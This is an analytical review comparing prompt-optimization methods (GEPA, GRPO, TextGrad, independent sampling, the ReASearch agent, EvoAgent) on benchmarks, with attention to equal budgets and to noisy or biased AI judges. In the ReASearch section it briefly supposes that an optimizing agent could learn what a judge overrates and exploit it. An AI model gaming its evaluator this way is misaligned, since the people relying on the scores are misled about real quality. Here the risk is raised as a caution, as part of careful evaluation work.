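Nearly all of GEPA's lead over GRPO comes from HotpotQA and HoVer. On the other four tasks, GEPA averages 53.6 and GRPO 53.0, both about five points above the starting prompts. On HotpotQA and HoVer, GEPA's rewriting model receives code-generated text listing the documents the pipeline failed to find, whereas GRPO receives only a number. The comparison is therefore good evidence that text feedback helps, but it provides little evidence about whether GEPA needs a population.

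GRPO leads on AIME-2025 by nine correct answers out of 150, from thirty questions asked five times each. That lead is too small to show that reinforcement learning is better at mathematics.

GRPO might also have done better. Its gain of one point on HotpotQA from 24,000 rollouts is very small. Agrawal and colleagues tried several training settings by hand, but in the main experiments they trained only a small set of added weights. Training all the weights on a shorter version of the HoVer pipeline left a similar gap. They note that other projects have used hundreds of thousands of rollouts. GEPA wins with this many rollouts, but the experiment can't show how GRPO would do with ten times as many.

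### GEPA against other prompt optimizers

In these experiments, MIPROv2, a Bayesian optimizer, proposed 18 instructions and 18 sets of worked examples for each module, then used the scores so far to choose which combinations to test. Agrawal and colleagues recorded how many rollouts it used on each task and stopped GEPA within 10.15% of that number. Trace and TextGrad, the two optimizers that read text feedback, had the same rollout limit. The table gives averages over the six tasks with GPT-4.1 mini.

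| Optimizer | Average test score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompts | 53.03 | – |
| Trace | 56.30 | +3.27 |
| MIPROv2, instructions only | 57.14 | +4.11 |
| MIPROv2 | 58.67 | +5.64 |
| TextGrad | 59.14 | +6.11 |
| GEPA | 65.22 | +12.19 |

TextGrad is the most informative comparison for GEPA because it uses feedback but revises only its current best prompt. Like Trace, it doesn't accept separate feedback for each module, which is a disadvantage on pipelines with several modules but can't matter on the two mathematics tasks, whose pipelines have only one. GEPA led TextGrad by 12.66 points on AIME-2025 and 0.29 on LiveBench-Math, and these leads are too uneven to settle whether evolution beats simpler search.

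The table has one score per optimizer and task, with no measure of how much reruns would vary. In the Harvard study of merging, different seeds moved GEPA's score by about 3 to 5 points on the noisier tasks. If every score had a standard deviation of 4 points, the difference between two six-task averages would have one of

4 × √(2/6) = 2.3

points. GEPA's six-point lead over TextGrad is therefore unlikely to be luck alone, though a lead of four points on a single task could be. Both models in these experiments date from 2025, so the sizes of the gains may not carry over to current ones.

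### Sampling many prompts and keeping the best

*Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) added plain independent sampling, which was not among those rival methods. This control shows a model a few random training examples, has it write prompts for the pipeline, scores them on 15 to 50 validation cases and keeps the best. The model never sees failures or revises earlier prompts.

On the same six tasks with GPT-4.1 mini, the control averaged 61.14, tied with GEPA in Chen's runs. The control used an average of 1,761 rollouts and cost $7.70, compared with 3,936 rollouts and $11.34 for GEPA. GEPA scored six points higher on HotpotQA and also led on LiveBench-Math, while the control led on IFBench, PUPA and HoVer. Each result comes from a single seed, and Chen does not present the study as a ranking at equal budgets.

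Much of the saving comes from smaller validation sets, which GEPA could use too. On HotpotQA, the control tested twenty prompts on fifty cases each. GEPA's published budget for that task is almost seven times as large, but each accepted prompt is scored on all 300 validation cases, so the budget covers at most 21 of them, about as many as the control tested.

On HoVer, by contrast, the control's first, small run did badly, so Chen reports a longer one with 7,068 rollouts, about GEPA's budget. Each prompt was tested on at most fifty cases, so the longer run tried well over a hundred prompts. Extra sampling could evidently replace feedback on this task, but it took several times as many attempts. Rerunning a method because its first result was weak also slightly favours that method.

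Chen's second experiment isolates one mechanism more cleanly. The optimizer StablePrompt uses reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the prompts. Chen removed the training, kept everything else, and averaged the results over three seeds. On two sets of classification tasks, the untrained version scored within 0.5 points of the original at about a third of the cost. It was 2.3 points worse on open-ended generation and 4.4 points worse on tasks where the model infers an instruction from examples. Running it for 100 rounds instead of 30 closed the 4.4-point gap.

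Gideoni and colleagues ran the same kind of test on programs. They gave ShinkaEvolve and two simple baselines $20 per problem on nine mathematical problems, and code checked every answer. One baseline samples programs independently. The other shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors and asks for new ones. Neither baseline uses scores until it picks its final program.

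Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the second baseline did so on six. These results cast some doubt on the idea that selecting good parents drives progress, although the researchers could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem. On one problem, the formulation mattered more than the choice of method. All three methods had improved a known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all three reached 0.3482 after the researchers reformulated the problem to allow more kinds of solution.

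### An agent that runs its own search

*The Optimizer Is the Agent* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed search loop with a reasoning agent called ReASearch. The agent can run a prompt on training cases, get the prompt's average validation score and analyse results with Python. It keeps a file of lessons and decides when to revise a prompt, recheck a gain or return to an earlier version. At the end it reviews the whole history and may choose a prompt other than the one with the highest validation score, or write a new one.

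ReASearch and GEPA both used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to improve system prompts for other models, with the same number of calls to those models. The table gives test scores averaged over three runs, on tasks with answer keys or automatic tests.

| Task | Start | GEPA | ReASearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME-2025 | 46.00 | 50.67 | 52.00 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 81.20 | 82.11 | 83.40 |
| HotpotQA | 63.00 | 65.80 | 67.60 |
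| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 35.56 | 42.22 | 53.33 |

The agent leads by 1.3 to 1.8 points on three tasks and by 11 points on Terminal-Bench. Terminal-Bench had few validation cases, so the highest validation score was an unreliable way to pick the best candidate, and an agent that can recheck suspicious gains has a clear advantage.

Two methods can make the same number of calls to the model being improved and still differ in cost. More than 70% of the agent's tool calls were for Python analysis, and the count of model calls excludes the tokens used for the reasoning behind them. A full run cost less than $20, which the researchers describe as comparable to GEPA's published cost, but the costs are matched less closely than the calls.

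The same agent also competed with evolutionary systems at writing programs, under the same limit on evaluations. It won most of these comparisons. One exception was a transaction-scheduling problem, where it scored 4,032 with Sonnet 4.6 and the evolutionary system AdaEvolve scored 4,292 (higher is better).

ReASearch still keeps several candidates and returns to old ones when a line of work fails, so its results are stronger evidence against fixed search rules than against keeping alternatives. The agent's freedom could also be a risk for the shop, because the agent reads the scoring history in detail and would have more chances than a simple rewriting model to detect what the judge overrates.

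### A new search for every task

Evolution at the level of single answers has a different rival, which is simply to run one agent once. Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, compared six multi-agent systems with a single agent on 3,302 tasks from ten benchmarks. All used GPT-4.1 and the same tools. One of the six, EvoAgent, runs a short evolutionary search for every task:

1. Three agents with different prompts answer the question.
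2. A model combines pairs of their prompts into five new agents.
3. It mutates prompts from that group to make eight more.
4. The program ranks the candidates by how well their answers agree with one another.
5. A model combines the answers of the top five into one.

No judge or answer key guides the search. Fitness is agreement, and the search discards its prompts when the task ends.

| | Single agent | EvoAgent |
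|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ten benchmarks | 76.65% | 79.70% |
| Recorded tokens per task | 23,713 | 30,037 |
| Accuracy on GAIA (research tasks with tools) | 37.58% | 36.36% |
| Recorded tokens per GAIA task | 459,653 | 1,573,919 |

EvoAgent scored about three points above the single agent in each of three runs, using 1.27 times the tokens. The other five systems scored below the single agent. But about 65 of EvoAgent's roughly 100 extra correct answers came from one benchmark of reasoning puzzles, and without that benchmark the gain is 1.2 points. On competition mathematics, accuracy fell from 48.9% to 36.7% with EvoAgent, although that set has only thirty questions. In a single run on GAIA, EvoAgent used 3.4 times the tokens without any gain.

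The low token use on the ten benchmarks is hard to explain. On the reasoning puzzles, recorded usage was 8,777 tokens per question for sixteen agents and a final summary, but 13,052 for one agent working alone. Perhaps the evolved agents answered with very little work, or some of their usage went unrecorded.

Combining five answers often improves results by itself, and Fu and colleagues did not compare EvoAgent with a plain vote among independently sampled answers. They acknowledge that separating the effects of prompt search and aggregation needs further experiments. Until someone runs them, extra sampling is at least as plausible an explanation for EvoAgent's gain as evolution.

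### Replications and null results

Other researchers have had mixed results with GEPA. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports a significant gain for a DeepSeek model on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, where a hand-written prompt gave no significant improvement. Part of the gain came from learning the answer key's conventions, such as exact values instead of decimals. The winning prompt was one of the first the search accepted, so the population had little chance to contribute. The result comes from one optimization run.

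In *p1* (2026), GEPA barely improved two small Qwen models on reasoning tests. The rival method, which trains a prompt writer by reinforcement learning on a few carefully chosen questions, produced clear gains. Giving GEPA those questions did not help, and its scores on each test varied by no more than a point. GEPA did better than the rival method on instruction following.

In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), GEPA searched for an instruction that would make Qwen3-8B endorse a user's actions only when a person answering the same message had done so. After about 8,000 scored replies, it had found nothing better than the original instruction. But the validation set had 1,000 prompts, so after testing the original, the budget allowed at most seven full tests of new instructions. A smaller validation set would have allowed more attempts, with noisier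 scores.

A successful search may need repeating when the model changes. Agrawal and colleagues found that prompts evolved with Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by 9.00 points, more than TextGrad achieved by optimizing for that model directly. In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), prompts evolved with DeepSeek-V3.2 worked well on that model, but hand-written prompts beat them on algebra with GLM 5 and on both benchmarks with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The reported percentages are consistent with sets of only 36 questions, so some of these differences may be one or two answers. But if prompts do not transfer reliably, the shop should count the cost of a new search each time it changes models.

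Prompts can also fail to transfer between tasks. On Terminal-Bench, *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) found that GEPA's prompt grew from 5 lines to 195 over two phases. The prompt included fixes for named tasks, with exact file paths and error messages. A variant that could change the agent's code produced no valid candidate in the first phase.

### When did the population earn its cost?

The most direct evidence is still the GEPA comparison in which per-case selection gained about twice as much as always revising the best prompt. Keeping the population required no extra rollouts, because the program had already stored every accepted candidate's scores.

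A population seems most likely to help on tasks like HotpotQA and HoVer, where several modules can fail in different ways and the feedback shows what is missing. A short search like the one on MATH-500 may end before a second family is useful. Where a model can write a good prompt from a few examples, as Chen found on IFBench and PUPA, independent sampling may find one before evolution finishes its first few generations.

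### Equal budgets with a judge

Of the benchmarks in these comparisons, PUPA is the closest to the shop's situation. It tests whether a pipeline can get help from an outside model without revealing a user's private information, which code alone can't score. *PAPILLON* (Li, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the benchmark, uses a judge to decide whether the reply is at least as good as a target reply, asking twice with the order of the two replies swapped. A model also checks whether each private detail appears in the message to the outside model.

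They compared the quality verdicts with human opinions on fifty pairs of replies. People agreed with the judge 70.8% of the time when it rated a reply worse, and 65.4% of the time, counting ties as agreement, when it rated a reply at least as good. Agrawal and colleagues describe their PUPA score as a combination of the same two parts, so a model probably supplied it during both selection and testing.

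The PUPA results give little reason to think that judge-scored tasks need a population of candidates. With GPT-4.1 mini, GEPA scored 94.47, TextGrad 85.68 and MIPROv2 83.37, but MIPROv2 rose to 91.85 when it optimized only instructions, without worked examples. GEPA's lead over its best rival is 2.6 points, on a measure that matches human judgments only about two-thirds of the time. Chen's control also did well on this task with 920 rollouts.

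Other judge-guided studies don't settle the question. Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization keeps only one prompt and did about as well as optimizers that used answer keys, which is some evidence for greedy rewriting. MADE, which evolves answers against a checklist, mostly compares its results with a single attempt, so extra sampling could explain some of its gains. No one seems to have compared judge-guided population search with judge-guided sampling on the same budget, using an independent score to evaluate the winners.

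Noise in the scores could hide a difference between evolution and simpler search. Gideoni and colleagues also compared independent sampling with ShinkaEvolve at designing agents for competition mathematics, taking ShinkaEvolve's original scores from its developers' paper. Both methods' original scores came from three passes over the problems. When Gideoni and colleagues reran the chosen designs ten times, the two methods' validation scores fell and did not clearly differ. On the test problems, both did worse than a simple majority vote designed by hand. The scores came from an answer key, so the noise was only in the agents' answers, and an erratic AI judge would add more.

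If a biased judge guided both searches and also scored the final comparison, it would probably favour evolution, because evolution can build new prompts from one the judge overrates, while independent sampling can only pick an overrated prompt from those a model would write anyway. The shop could run each search for 520 rollouts and have staff compare the two winning prompts' replies blind.
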